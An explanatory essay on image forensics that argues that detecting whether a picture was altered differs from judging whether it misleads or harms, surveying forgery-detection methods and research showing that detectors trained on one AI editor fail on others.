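# Why detecting whether an image was altered is not enough to defend against harmful manipulated media

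## Three separate questions: was it altered, does it mislead, does it harm

Image forensics studies how to tell from an image file whether someone changed the picture after a camera took it. Its standard tool is the forgery detector, a program that looks for statistical signs of alteration in the image data and returns a score or a verdict of "edited" or "authentic". People use manipulated media, meaning doctored or fabricated pictures and videos, for fraud, harassment and political deception. A defence against these uses has to determine whether a picture misleads or harms anyone, which a forgery detector does not do.

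A social media moderator reviewing a reported photograph and its caption can leave the post up, attach a warning or remove it. The choice depends on whether someone altered the photograph, whether the post would mislead viewers who believe it, and whether anyone would be harmed as a result. Fact-checkers deciding what to rate and editors deciding what to print face much the same questions.

Platforms have used similar tests for years. When Twitter (now X) announced a policy on manipulated media in February 2020, Fortune (2020) reported that its staff would check whether someone had "significantly" altered the photo or video, whether the user had shared it "in a deceptive manner", and whether it threatened public safety or could cause harm. Meeting either of the first two tests could bring a warning label, but removal was likely only if Twitter also expected real-world harm. X's *Synthetic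 and manipulated media policy* (2023) required two things for any violation. The post had to contain deceptively altered media or present media in a false context, and it had to be likely to cause serious harm or widespread confusion. Moderators could therefore act on an unaltered photograph presented in a false context. X also exempted retouched photos and colour-corrected videos because such edits do not fundamentally change what a picture means.

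Meta similarly separates the questions for the outside fact-checkers who rate posts on Facebook and Instagram. Under Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, last updated in May 2024, they rate an edited picture "Altered" only if the edit goes "beyond adjustments for clarity or quality" and could mislead people. They rate a genuine photograph "False" if it is offered as proof of an unrelated event.

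Alteration and harm therefore vary independently, and every combination of them occurs:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Altered** | A holiday photo with the red-eye removed | A photo submitted to show that a fire hazard is gone, with two parked vehicles edited out |
| **Unaltered** | A holiday photo as the camera took it, with a true caption | A genuine photo of an undamaged town, taken before a disaster and posted as if taken after it |

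The fire-safety photograph is a real case from *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of fabricated images that circulated online, which took it from a report by the Chinese outlet Dazhong News. The undamaged town is adapted from an example in Meta's guidelines. It is an out-of-context image, meaning an unaltered picture presented with a false caption, date or place. Yu and colleagues had to exclude such pictures from their collection because a genuine photograph with the wrong date can support a false story without containing any fabricated content. The moderator needs pictures sorted by the columns of this table, but a forgery detector sorts them by the rows.

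Whether an image misleads is also a separate question from whether it harms. *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a photograph from which someone has removed a warning sign with one in which someone has swapped a dessert. Both edits would give a believing viewer a false idea of the scene, but a false idea about a dessert rarely harms anyone. An image can also do harm without deceiving anyone. People used Grok, the chatbot on X, to undress women in photographs, which according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) "terrorized many women". Such an image can humiliate the person shown even if every viewer knows it is fake.

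Even whether an image was altered can be unclear, because a photograph that nobody edited after the camera produced it can still contain made-up content. Smartphones now run generative AI as part of the camera's own processing, mostly for digital zoom and night photography, and it can invent detail that the lens never recorded. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes most of this invented detail as arguably benign, such as sharper edges and textures. But the same processing can make writing unreadable or subtly change a face, sometimes enough to affect who the person appears to be.

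In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) count a picture as synthetic for a given task only if a generative step materially changed the property that the task is about. A photograph with invented texture on a brick wall can still be used as evidence of who stood in front of the wall, but one with invented detail in the person's face cannot. The definition is sensible, but nobody can apply it from the image data alone, because the data do not include the purpose the picture is used for.

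### Terms

An edited image changes part or all of an existing picture, called the source image. A fully generated image has no source image, because a model produced the whole scene. A deepfake is a forgery made with AI, often showing a real person doing or saying something that never happened. A cheapfake is a forgery that needs little skill and no AI. Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020) lists typical cheapfake methods, such as cutting out part of a video, changing its speed or dubbing in different audio. Whether a forgery is a deepfake or a cheapfake is a poor guide to the damage it does. Leibowicz (2025), in *Regulating Reality*, a study of how companies, civil society and governments handle AI-generated media, points out that people can deceive, defame and harass without AI, and that cheapfakes may do just as much harm as deepfakes.

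An instruction-based editor is an AI model that changes a photo from a written request, such as "remove the sign". It blurs the line between edited and generated images because the result looks like the source with one thing changed, but the model usually regenerates the whole picture, so nearly every pixel is new. This matters for detection because older forgery methods, such as pasting in part of another photograph, leave local traces. A trace is a measurable regularity that a camera, file format or editing tool leaves in the image data, such as the seam around a pasted object. Nguyen and colleagues explain that regeneration largely erases local traces and leaves the editor's own trace across the whole image.

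A pixel-level check is any test that looks for statistical signs of alteration without considering what the picture shows. Forgery detectors use these checks for detection, localisation or both. Detection classifies the whole image as altered or unaltered, while localisation marks which pixels or regions someone changed. A detector can do well at one task and badly at the other.

Researchers usually report detection performance as AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance, in per cent, that the detector scores a random edited image higher than a random authentic one. A score of 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Suppose a detector scores two edited images at 0.9 and 0.4 and two authentic ones at 0.6 and 0.2. The edited image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an edited and an authentic image, so the AUC is 75.

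Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn a score into a verdict. The true positive rate is the share of edited images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of authentic images that it flags. With a cut-off of 0.7, the detector in the example catches one of the two edited images and flags neither authentic one, so its true positive rate is 50 per cent and its false positive rate is 0. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 catches both edited images but also flags one authentic image, which raises the rates to 100 and 50 per cent. AUC summarises the ranking across all cut-offs, so it doesn't show a moderator which one to use. All three measures also count "edited" as the right answer for every edited image, whether it is a retouched holiday photo or a forged piece of evidence.

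### Two objections to relying on detection

*Edited Media Understanding* (Da, Forbes and colleagues, 2020) argues that detection is not a full defence, for two reasons it labels intent and robustness.

They argued that most manipulations have an innocuous purpose, such as touching up holiday photos or removing red-eye, while harmful ones "alter what can be reasonably inferred from the image". They also argued that modern detectors may not be robust, because they score well on benchmarks by spotting low-level patterns such as noise. These detectors risk overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of known editing methods instead of something common to all editing, so a new method might get past them.

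*Edited Media Understanding Frames* (Da, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) describes someone who darkens a relative's skin in a family photo because the background light made the person look pale. This is ordinary colour correction and generally harmless. The paper contrasts it with the darkening of skin in campaign advertisements showing Barack Obama or Raphael Warnock, the Black Democratic candidate in a 2020–21 Senate race in Georgia, which it calls "clearly meant as a harmful edit". Both edits can change the pixels in the same way, by lowering the brightness of a region that contains a face. A flawless detector would label both pictures "edited", and flawless localisation would outline both faces.

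The difference between the cases lies outside the altered region. One advertisement by Warnock's opponent, Kelly Loeffler, showed the darkened photograph over footage of riots, according to a Politico article quoted by Political Wire (2020). Salon's *Kelly Loeffler’s new Facebook ad darkens skin of Raphael Warnock* (2021) found that the campaign spent ten times as much promoting a later advertisement as it spent on another from the same day that used untouched clips. These details offer evidence of purpose that measuring brightness cannot, but they do not prove what the campaign meant, and "clearly" is the judgement of Da and colleagues.

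The introduction to the 2021 version leaves out the two-part list and emphasizes purpose, stating that knowing why someone made an edit is "necessary for identifying harm". That claim is too strong. Intent (what the person who made or posted an edit wanted it to do) is different from implication (what a viewer who believed the picture would infer from it). An edit made as a joke can still mislead people once it spreads beyond its first audience.

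A recent dispute shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. In January 2026 the US Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney. About half an hour later the White House account posted what looked like the same photograph. PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) describes Levy Armstrong's expression in the first version as "detachment and defiance", while in the second she has tears running down her face. The digital-rights group EFF wrote that the alteration had also darkened her skin.

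The source image was public, so nobody needed a detector, and the argument was about purpose. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, reports that officials defended the post as a meme, and that David Rand, who studies information science at Cornell, thought this label was presumably meant to shield them from criticism. Rand also found the image's purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoonish pictures the administration had shared before. Its implication is much easier to state, because anyone who took the picture as real would believe that Levy Armstrong had wept during her arrest. A moderator can start assessing that implication straight away, but might never reach a decision if they had to establish motive first. Nguyen and colleagues similarly use "intent" to mean the plausible uses of an edit, not its author's motive.

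### What a better detector could and could not fix

Of the two objections, only the one about intent would hold against a perfect detector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform receives 10,000 pictures in a day, of which 2,000 are edited, and that 40 of the edited pictures and 10 of the unedited ones do harm. A perfect detector, with an AUC of 100, a true positive rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero, flags all 2,000 edited pictures and nothing else. Only 40 of those flagged pictures, or 2 per cent, are harmful, and the 10 harmful originals are not flagged. Further work on the detector cannot change either figure, because it already identifies every edit correctly.

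"Edited" and "harmful" are different properties, and how often they coincide in a particular stream of pictures is a question of fact. Da and colleagues assert that most edits are innocuous but give no count. They are very likely right about general photo-sharing services. In a narrower setting, the share of harmful edits could be much higher, and the detector's result would be close to the answer the user needs. An inspector who accepts only untouched photographs as evidence can reject an edited one without asking why it was edited.

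The robustness objection is an empirical claim that better detectors could overturn. Da and colleagues cautiously describe a risk of overfitting and what a novel attack "might" do, and they ran no tests of their own on forgery detectors. A detector that stayed accurate on editing tools absent from its training would be strong evidence against the objection. So far the evidence supports it. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that no released detector exceeded an AUC of 58 on local and regional edits by one popular instruction-based editor. Even if the next generation of detectors does better, the objection about intent will be just as strong.

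As a remedy, Da and colleagues proposed training a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, to explain why someone made an edit and what it implies. This directly addresses the objection about intent. Detection is still necessary, though, because in their main task the model receives the source image alongside the edited one, so its input already shows that someone changed the picture. A moderator reviewing a suspicious post seldom has the source image. The worry about robustness also remains, since a model that learns about purpose from one collection of edits can overfit to it, just as a forgery detector can.

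## Running a pixel-level check: what detectors measure

Taking and saving a digital photograph leaves traces throughout the file, and editing one part of the picture usually disturbs some of the traces there. Most forgery detectors look for the resulting mismatch between that part and the rest of the image. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (Kwon, Nam and colleagues, 2021) describes the idea that altered regions differ statistically from untouched ones as a fundamental assumption of the field. Different edits disturb different traces, so a check that exposes one forgery can miss another.

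### Repeated JPEG compression

JPEG, a very common format for photographs, saves space by rounding numbers. The software divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 numbers called coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern of light and dark, from smooth to finely detailed. The software divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores it. When someone opens the file, the software multiplies the stored number by the step size, but the rounding has already lost the exact value. A larger step size makes the file smaller but lowers the picture quality.

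Anyone who edits a JPEG and saves it as a JPEG again puts the untouched parts through this rounding twice. Suppose the camera used a step of 5 for a particular coefficient and the editing program used a step of 3. After the first save the coefficient can only be a multiple of 5. The second save divides it by 3 and rounds again:

| Value after the first save | Divided by 3 | Number stored by the second save |
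|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 6.67 | 7 |
| 25 | 8.33 | 8 |

A histogram shows how many blocks have each stored number, with one bin per number. In this example, bins 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 contain blocks, and bins 1, 4 and 6 are empty. The pattern repeats every five bins, so bins 9 and 11 are empty too.

Suppose someone pasted in a face from an uncompressed picture before the second save. The face goes through only that save, which divides a coefficient of 12 by the step of 3 and puts it in bin 4. In the untouched part of the photograph, the first save would have rounded the same 12 to 10, and the second would have put it in bin 3. Blocks with coefficients in bins 1, 4 and 6 therefore point to the pasted face.

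Lin, He and colleagues (2009), in *Fast, automatic and fine-grained tampered JPEG image detection via DCT coefficient analysis*, derived a formula for these patterns. If the first step is *q₁* and the second is *q₂*, the number of original whole-number values that end up in bin *u* is

*n(u)* = *q₁* × ( ⌊(*q₂*/*q₁*)(*u* + ½)⌋ − ⌈(*q₂*/*q₁*)(*u* − ½)⌉ + 1 )

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With steps of 5 and 3, bin 3 receives 5 × (2 − 2 + 1) = 5 values and bin 4 receives 5 × (2 − 3 + 1) = 0. The pattern repeats every *q₁*/gcd(*q₁*, *q₂*) bins, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. If the second step is larger than the first, the histogram can have regular peaks and dips instead of gaps. If the two steps are equal, or the second is an exact multiple of the first, the repeat length is a single bin and there is no pattern to find.

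Lin and colleagues used the histogram to estimate how likely each block was to be part of an altered region. In the example, three of every five bins fill up, so an untouched block has roughly a one in three chance of landing in any particular one of them. A pasted block has a one in five chance of landing in any of the five. If both kinds of block are equally likely initially, a block in bin 3 has a 37.5 per cent chance of being pasted (0.2 divided by 0.2 + 0.333), and a block in bin 4 is certain to be. In real photographs, pasted blocks partly fill the gaps and a single coefficient is weak evidence, so the method combines the evidence from many coefficients in each block and draws a map of the suspicious blocks.

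A pasted region usually lacks the gaps even if it came from another JPEG, because its old grid of 8-by-8 blocks rarely lines up exactly with the new one. Kwon and colleagues put the chance of a misalignment at 63 in 64. Regions painted in or filled with synthetic texture also lack the gaps, so the check doesn't depend on how the forger made the new content.

The double-JPEG check depends on the history of the rest of the picture. Lin and colleagues warn that it fails if the source image was not a JPEG, or if someone resized, rotated or cropped the whole picture in a way that shifted the grid. *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics* (2019) reports that a second save at lower quality easily hides the pattern. *A New Benchmark and Model for Challenging Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) notes that two saves with identical step sizes leave very little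 trace in a histogram. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the detection rate averaged only about 60 per cent across compression settings and fell to chance when both saves used the same quality.

### Sensor noise

Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel of a camera sensor react slightly more or less strongly to light than it should. These differences stay the same from one photograph to the next, so every picture from the camera contains the same faint pattern, which researchers call photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU).

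Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, in *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, used the camera sensor's noise pattern to find forged regions. They took 300 photographs from one camera, ran each through a noise-removal filter and subtracted the filtered version from the original to isolate the noise. Averaging the results mostly cancelled the random noise and remaining traces of the scenes, leaving the sensor's pattern. They then measured how closely the noise in a suspicious region matched the pattern at the same position. They treated the region as forged unless fewer than one in 1,000 regions from elsewhere would match as well.

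Pasting in part of another photograph breaks the match with the sensor's pattern. So does moving an object within a photograph, because the pattern belongs to fixed positions on the sensor. Lukáš and colleagues made six forgeries, including a duplicated duck and a man whose head came from another photograph by the same camera. The test correctly classed the altered region as forged in all six, even after they saved the pictures again at a JPEG quality of 70. They judged that no earlier method would have exposed the head swap. However, they had selected the regions by hand, so the experiment shows that the test can confirm a suspicion but gives little evidence of how well it searches a whole picture.

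An edit that doesn't move any pixels can leave the sensor's noise pattern in place. Evenly darkening a face, for example, weakens the noise in proportion to the picture, so the face should still match the sensor unless it becomes almost black. This check could therefore miss edits like the skin-darkening in the campaign advertisements described earlier. The check can also raise false alarms, because the pattern is missing from overexposed areas, faint in dark ones and hard to extract from busy textures.

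The method needs the camera or a set of other photographs taken with it, and a moderator seldom has either. Image processing in recent phones is a further problem because it leaves patterns that many phones share. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) traced false matches between different Samsung phones to one such pattern.

In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested whether 30 recent phones from Google, Samsung and Apple still leave an individual noise pattern in their photographs. The usual score measures how much better a photograph's noise matches a phone's pattern in the correct position than in shifted positions, and investigators have commonly accepted a score above 60 as a match. No fixed cut-off, including 60, cleanly separated the phone that took a picture from others of the same model. The scores overlapped most for the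 iPhone 17 Pro Max.

Loison and colleagues then subtracted the average score for other phones of the same model and software version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture scores 90 against the suspect's phone and an average of 70 against the others. A cut-off of 60 would probably accept many of the phones, but the difference of 20 is evidence that the suspect's phone took the picture. This correction improved the results substantially, especially for Apple phones, so some of the individual pattern seems to survive. However, the correction requires several other phones of the same model, and the test left out pictures taken with digital zoom. The test also covered only identifying which phone took a picture. Finding an edited region should be harder, since a small region contains much less of the pattern than a whole photograph.

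### Resized and duplicated regions

Other checks look for traces that an edit adds. A forger often has to resize or rotate a pasted object to make it fit, and the software then calculates new pixels from old ones. Farid's *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection* explains this with a row of pixels enlarged to about twice its length. A row with brightness values 10, 20 and 40 becomes 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40, where every second value is exactly the average of its neighbours. This regular pattern is unlikely to occur naturally.

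The investigator knows neither which pixels the software calculated nor the rule it used. Farid describes an algorithm that guesses one, uses the guess to estimate the other, and repeats until the two are consistent. Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, showed that the approach works on uncompressed files and on JPEG and GIF images with minimal compression. The method cannot detect an object pasted at its original size, such as the duplicated duck. Lin and colleagues add that a forger can defeat it by resizing the whole picture afterwards. Shrinking an authentic photograph for a website also creates the trace, across the whole image.

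Copying one part of a picture over another, for example to cover a person with nearby grass, leaves two matching regions. These regions could have far too many shapes and positions to compare every possible pair. Farid describes methods that cut the picture into small blocks, summarise each block in a few numbers and sort the summaries so that similar blocks end up next to each other. If many pairs of similar blocks lie the same distance and direction apart, someone has probably copied a region.

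Faster methods compare only distinctive points, such as corners. *An Evaluation of Popular Copy-Move Forgery Detection Approaches* (2012) tested both types using 48 photographs and 87 copied snippets. The faster methods performed well overall but poorly on low-contrast and repetitive content, where comparing blocks gave clearly better results. Neither type can detect an object that came from a different photograph. *Discriminating Original Region from Duplicated One in Copy-Move Forgery* (2019) also notes that the resulting mask marks both regions without showing which is the original.

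### Detectors that learn from examples

Researchers now mostly train neural networks on examples instead of writing a separate rule for each trace. Each altered training image comes with a mask, a black-and-white picture of the same size that marks the altered pixels. The network predicts a mask, and training adjusts the network to bring the prediction closer to the correct mask. Kwon and colleagues, for example, gave their network the JPEG coefficients as well as the visible pixels so it could learn the compression patterns described above.

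*Image Manipulation Detection by Multi-View Multi-Scale Supervision* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced a detector called MVSS-Net. Earlier networks were mostly trained only on altered images and raised many false alarms on authentic ones. Chen and colleagues trained MVSS-Net on a public collection of 5,063 altered and 7,491 authentic images. The network takes a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels and processes it in two branches. One looks for artefacts along the edges of altered regions, and the other filters out the picture's content and examines the remaining noise. The network combines the results from both branches to give each pixel a probability of being altered, and these probabilities form the mask.

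The highest probability in the mask becomes the score for the whole image, and a score above 0.5 gives the verdict "edited". A few pixels with wrongly high values can therefore cause a false alarm. The design also relies heavily on finding the edges of an edited region. During training, errors in locating them had a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.16 for errors in the mask and 0.04 for errors in the verdict.

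In *TruFor*, Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 24,757 unaltered photographs from 1,475 camera models to extract a noise "fingerprint" from any picture. The network learned to produce similar fingerprints for patches with the same camera model, position in the frame and processing history, and different fingerprints otherwise. A pasted patch can therefore stand out even if the forger used a method that was not in the training data.

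A second network takes the fingerprint together with the colour image and produces two maps. The anomaly map marks pixels that look altered, and the confidence map shows where the anomaly map is reliable, since untouched areas can also have unusual statistics. A small classifier condenses both maps into a score between 0 and 1, again with 0.5 as the usual threshold. The second network and the classifier did train on altered images with masks, so TruFor still depends partly on known kinds of forgery.

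The threshold can matter as much as the network. Guillaro and colleagues tested MVSS-Net on Columbia, a collection of spliced photographs, and it achieved an almost perfect AUC of 98.4. But with the threshold at 0.5, its accuracy averaged over edited and authentic images was only 66.7 per cent, while TruFor's was 98.4 per cent. Picking a better threshold for MVSS-Net would require a sample of pictures like those it will be used on, already labelled as edited or authentic, and users often don't have one.

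Sharing a picture also weakens the traces, because social networks compress and resize uploads. On another collection, TruFor's masks scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the correct masks. The score fell to 0.685 for copies shared on Facebook and to 0.465 for copies sent through WhatsApp.

Researchers still use these designs as reference points. *GIFTBench* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retests TruFor and borrows a training procedure named after MVSS-Net. The paper's own detector, ForenScope, builds on DINOv2, a large vision network that learned general features from unlabelled images. ForenScope predicts the whole-image score and the mask separately, so a wrong score does not automatically erase a correct mask. It draws the mask by combining information from four depths of the network at three resolutions.

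*EARG-Net* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), another detector, searches for seams more directly. It covers small patches along the strong edges in a picture and has an AI model repaint them from their surroundings. The repainted version tends to resemble the original in authentic areas but differ around an inserted object, because the model fills the gap with plausible background. The detector subtracts one version from the other and uses the difference, along with the original picture, to produce a mask and a verdict.

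In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to write out its reasoning, then give a verdict and draw a box around the suspected edit. A separate model turns the box and the reasoning into a detailed mask. The researchers rewarded the first model for correct verdicts, accurate boxes and the right output format, but did not check whether its reasoning was true. The written explanation can therefore be wrong even when the verdict is correct, so users should check it before relying on it.

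### Why AI editors can leave no seam

An AI tool that repaints only a selected area creates much the same mismatch as pasting. The new patch never passed through the camera's sensor or its first JPEG save, so it lacks the noise pattern and histogram gaps of its surroundings. Yu, Shi and colleagues argue that even advanced generative models often leave subtle artefacts along the patch's boundary. Many generative models also build a picture by enlarging a coarse internal version in stages, which can leave faint repeating patterns inside the patch, much as resizing does.

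Instruction-based editors, by contrast, usually regenerate the whole picture. If someone asks one to remove a warning sign from a photograph of a street, the model generates both the bare wall where the sign hung and the parked cars beside it, although the cars look the same as before. Neither area contains the camera's noise or the original file's compression marks, and saving the new file compresses both in the same way. A check that compares one region with another therefore finds no mismatch.

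Lin and colleagues excluded this case by defining a tampered image as one with both changed and unchanged regions. Guillaro and colleagues acknowledge that TruFor cannot detect fully generated images, and a regenerated photograph is very similar to a fully generated image at the pixel level. This helps explain the near-chance scores that Nguyen and colleagues reported for one popular editor.

In principle, a detector could still learn to recognise the editor's trace, or an investigator with the original camera could find that the camera's noise is missing from the entire picture. But either check could give the same result whether the user had asked the editor to remove the sign or to sharpen the picture. If someone pastes only the changed area back into the source image, the seam returns and the older checks could detect it.

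### What a positive result means, and who needs one

A positive result from any of these checks means that the statistics of the file, or part of it, differ from those of an untouched photograph. Farid points out that accidentally re-saving a picture while viewing it can cause such a difference. Lin and colleagues note that a check that treated double compression as proof of forgery would have wrongly flagged half of their 10,000 test images, which were authentic pictures saved twice. Adobe's *Spotting Image Manipulation with AI*, which describes a detector the company's researchers helped develop, acknowledges that such techniques do not necessarily establish the "absolute truth" of a photo.

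A negative result means only that the check found no such difference. Dou and colleagues found that detectors trained on one kind of edit mostly missed unfamiliar kinds and raised few false alarms, so a negative result may just mean that the detector wasn't trained on the kind of edit used.

In some settings, however, the user does need to know whether someone altered the file. Lukáš and colleagues give the example of digital pictures used as evidence in court. Kwon and colleagues imagine a surveillance image from which someone has removed a suspect, falsely suggesting that the suspect was never at the scene. A court would also want to know where the image was changed, because removing a person would affect the case very differently from brightening a doorway. Lukáš and colleagues recommend running several checks and weighing the results together, since each fails under different conditions.

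Investigators in these settings also tend to have better material than a moderator does. An insurer can ask a claimant for the original file, which social networks haven't damaged, and for other photographs from the same phone, which supply the reference pattern for a sensor-noise check. If the dent in a photographed car door lacks the phone's pattern while the rest of the door has it, the insurer has good reason to inspect the car. The difficulties with recent phones still apply, so the result is a weaker reason to reject the claim outright.

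In a scientific figure, the image may itself be the data. A duplicated patch of cells can present one observation as two, and a check for matching regions looks for this kind of duplication. The check cannot tell which patch is the original, but that hardly matters here because one of the two supposed observations has no data behind it either way. The duplication may still be an honest mistake made while assembling the figure, so the journal would need to see the original images before accusing anyone of fraud.

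## Testing a detector on editing methods it has not seen

A forgery detector's published score usually comes from testing it on pictures made with the same editing tools as its training pictures. Moderators and insurers can't choose which tools forgers use, and new tools keep appearing, so they need to know how a detector performs on tools it wasn't trained on before they trust it.

### What a fair test requires

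At a minimum, a detector should be tested on images kept out of its training. If a photograph of a street appears in training and an edited copy of it appears in the test, the detector may score well because it has memorized the street. To avoid this in GIFTBench, their collection of altered images, Dou and colleagues divided the source photographs into a training pool and a test pool before making any forgeries. Anything they pasted into a photograph came from the same pool as the photograph.

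A fair test has to keep every image made with certain editing tools out of the detector's training data. Holding back only one type of edit, such as changed facial expressions, doesn't help much if the same program made the edits in both the training and test images, because the detector may recognise the program.

Edited and authentic test images also need matching file formats and sizes. Nano-Banana, Google's instruction-based editor, writes PNG files in a few fixed sizes, while authentic photographs in research collections are often camera JPEGs in many sizes, so a program could separate the two by file dimensions alone. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) removes part of this difference by compressing the synthetic images in several collections as JPEGs before testing.

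Nguyen and colleagues cropped authentic photographs to the sizes of the edited ones, resized both, and saved the edited ones as JPEGs one extra time to imitate the save a camera makes. They then applied the same final compression to all the images and checked whether simple file properties, such as dimensions and bytes per pixel, could still predict which were edited. These checks reached AUCs of 53 and 54, close to the 50 expected from guessing.

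Some differences in resizing remained in their test sets. To measure the effect, they took 480 edits with their source photographs and processed both images in each pair identically. Their own detector's AUC fell from 92.9 to 88.2, and that of a retrained TruFor fell from 99.3 to 96.7. A few points of the original scores had therefore come from differences in file processing.

A fair test also reports misses separately from false alarms. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, half the images were edited. A detector called PIM flagged 93.7 per cent of the edited images and 89.1 per cent of the authentic ones, while another, HiFi-Net, flagged 3.1 and 2.5 per cent. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 52.3 and 50.3 per cent, even though a platform using PIM would wrongly flag most authentic images and one using HiFi-Net would miss nearly all edited ones.

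Averages across tools can also hide a failure. A hypothetical detector with an AUC of 95 on nine editors and 50 on a tenth would average 90.5, but it would be useless against anyone who uses the tenth. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend judging a detector by its weakest relevant environment. They point to the NTIRE 2026 test, which combines pictures from 42 generators with 36 kinds of later processing.

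### Near-perfect scores on one editor

Nguyen and colleagues collected 253,212 edits that Nano-Banana made from written instructions and 171,142 authentic photographs. Each edit also has a label for its plausible intent, which the detection tests don't use. The main test contains 1,950 edits of 13 types, such as adding an object, replacing text or changing a background, and 1,950 authentic photographs, nearly all of which are the sources of those edits.

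No released detector exceeded an AUC of 58 in this test. TruFor scored 47.3 and MVSS-Net 43.4, so both tended to give authentic photographs slightly higher scores than edited ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned three detectors by training them further on 10,000 Nano-Banana edits, each paired with its source photograph. TruFor's AUC rose to 99.1, MVSS-Net's to 100.0 and PIM's to 98.7. At its usual cut-off, TruFor now detected 93.8 per cent of the edits and wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of the authentic photographs.

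The detectors did just as well on three types of edit missing from their training: changed expressions, moved objects and changed fonts. TruFor again scored 99.1. A company could truthfully advertise this as 99 per cent on unseen types of edit, even though the same model, Nano-Banana, made every edit in training and testing.

Other results suggested that the detectors were not responding to the edits themselves. Even after fine-tuning, TruFor located edits poorly. The overlap between its mask and the correct mask averaged 30.8 per cent of the area covered by either. The researchers' own detector, a small vision-language model trained to give a verdict and draw boxes around edits, drew its box around the whole image for 65 per cent of the edits it caught. It also caught edits that left no visible evidence almost as often as those that did (58.5 against 60.3 per cent).

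### Recognising the tool instead of the change

To separate the editor from the edit, Nguyen and colleagues took 390 of the source photographs and gave the same instructions to a second editor, Qwen-Image-Edit. They processed each photograph and its two edits together. They also tried the detectors on edits by DALL-E 2, an older model, from a separate collection of photographs. The table gives the AUC of each detector after training on Nano-Banana edits:

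| Detector | Nano-Banana | Qwen-Image-Edit | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 94.1 | 41.2 | 47.4 |
| MVSS-Net | 100.0 | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| PIM | 93.2 | 70.3 | 54.6 |
| The researchers' own detector | 78.8 | 66.9 | 48.0 |

After fine-tuning, TruFor was near-perfect on edits from one method but worse than guessing on DALL-E 2 edits of the same scenes with the same requested changes. Fine-tuning had made it worse at detecting the DALL-E 2 edits, on which the released version had scored 60.3.

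On a further set of 4,893 edits by 18 editors, the fine-tuned TruFor's AUC ranged from 27.8 to 61.2, depending on the editor. Treating low scores as a sign of editing would help only with editors for which the AUC is below 50, so anyone reversing the scores this way would need to know which editor the forger had used.

On those 18 editors combined, MVSS-Net had the highest AUC of the detectors trained on Nano-Banana edits, at 59.6. At its fixed cut-off, it missed nearly all the edits, flagging 2.2 per cent of them and 0.3 per cent of the authentic photographs. If a platform received 1,000 edited and 1,000 authentic pictures, MVSS-Net would flag 22 edited ones and 3 authentic ones. A flag would be fairly strong evidence of editing, since 88 per cent of flagged pictures would be edited. But 978 of the 1,975 pictures that passed, or 49.5 per cent, would also be edited, so a pass would be almost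 no evidence that a picture was authentic.

The trace test by Nguyen and colleagues shows more directly what the detectors had learned. The researchers made several versions of each of 630 edited pictures and processed them all identically. One version was the full edit. Another undid the edit by copying the changed region back from the source photograph, but kept the editor's output everywhere else. A third was the source photograph with only the changed region pasted in from the editor's output.

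Pasting can itself leave a seam, so they also made a control. They pasted the same region into the source photograph from a copy of that photograph, after putting the copy through the same compression and resizing as the edit. The table shows how well each detector separated each version from the source, as an AUC:

| Version | TruFor, fine-tuned | MVSS-Net, fine-tuned | TruFor, as released |
|---|---|---|---|
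| Full edit | 96.4 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
| Editor's output with the edit undone | 82.4 | 98.5 | 52.1 |
| Edited region alone | 71.9 | 92.1 | 50.4 |
| Seam control | 49.0 | 50.7 | 49.7 |

Suppose the instruction was to remove a warning sign. In the version with the edit undone, the sign is back and the picture shows the same scene as the source. A detector that responded only to the missing sign would score about 50 on this version, but the fine-tuned TruFor scored 82.4. Pasting does not explain that score, because the seam control scored 49.0. TruFor must therefore be responding to something that Nano-Banana leaves in the parts of the picture it was not asked to change.

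The important comparison is between the 82.4 that TruFor scored with the edit undone and the 50 it should have scored if it were detecting the change. Its 71.9 for the edited region alone doesn't show that it also recognises the change, because Nano-Banana generated the pixels in that region too and they can carry the same trace. The gap between 82.4 and 71.9 doesn't prove much by itself either, because the changed region usually covers a minority of the picture, so the version with the edit undone contains more of the editor's pixels.

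Labeling the version with the edit undone as "edited" is still defensible, because an AI editor produced most of its pixels, but the label doesn't show whether the sign is really there.

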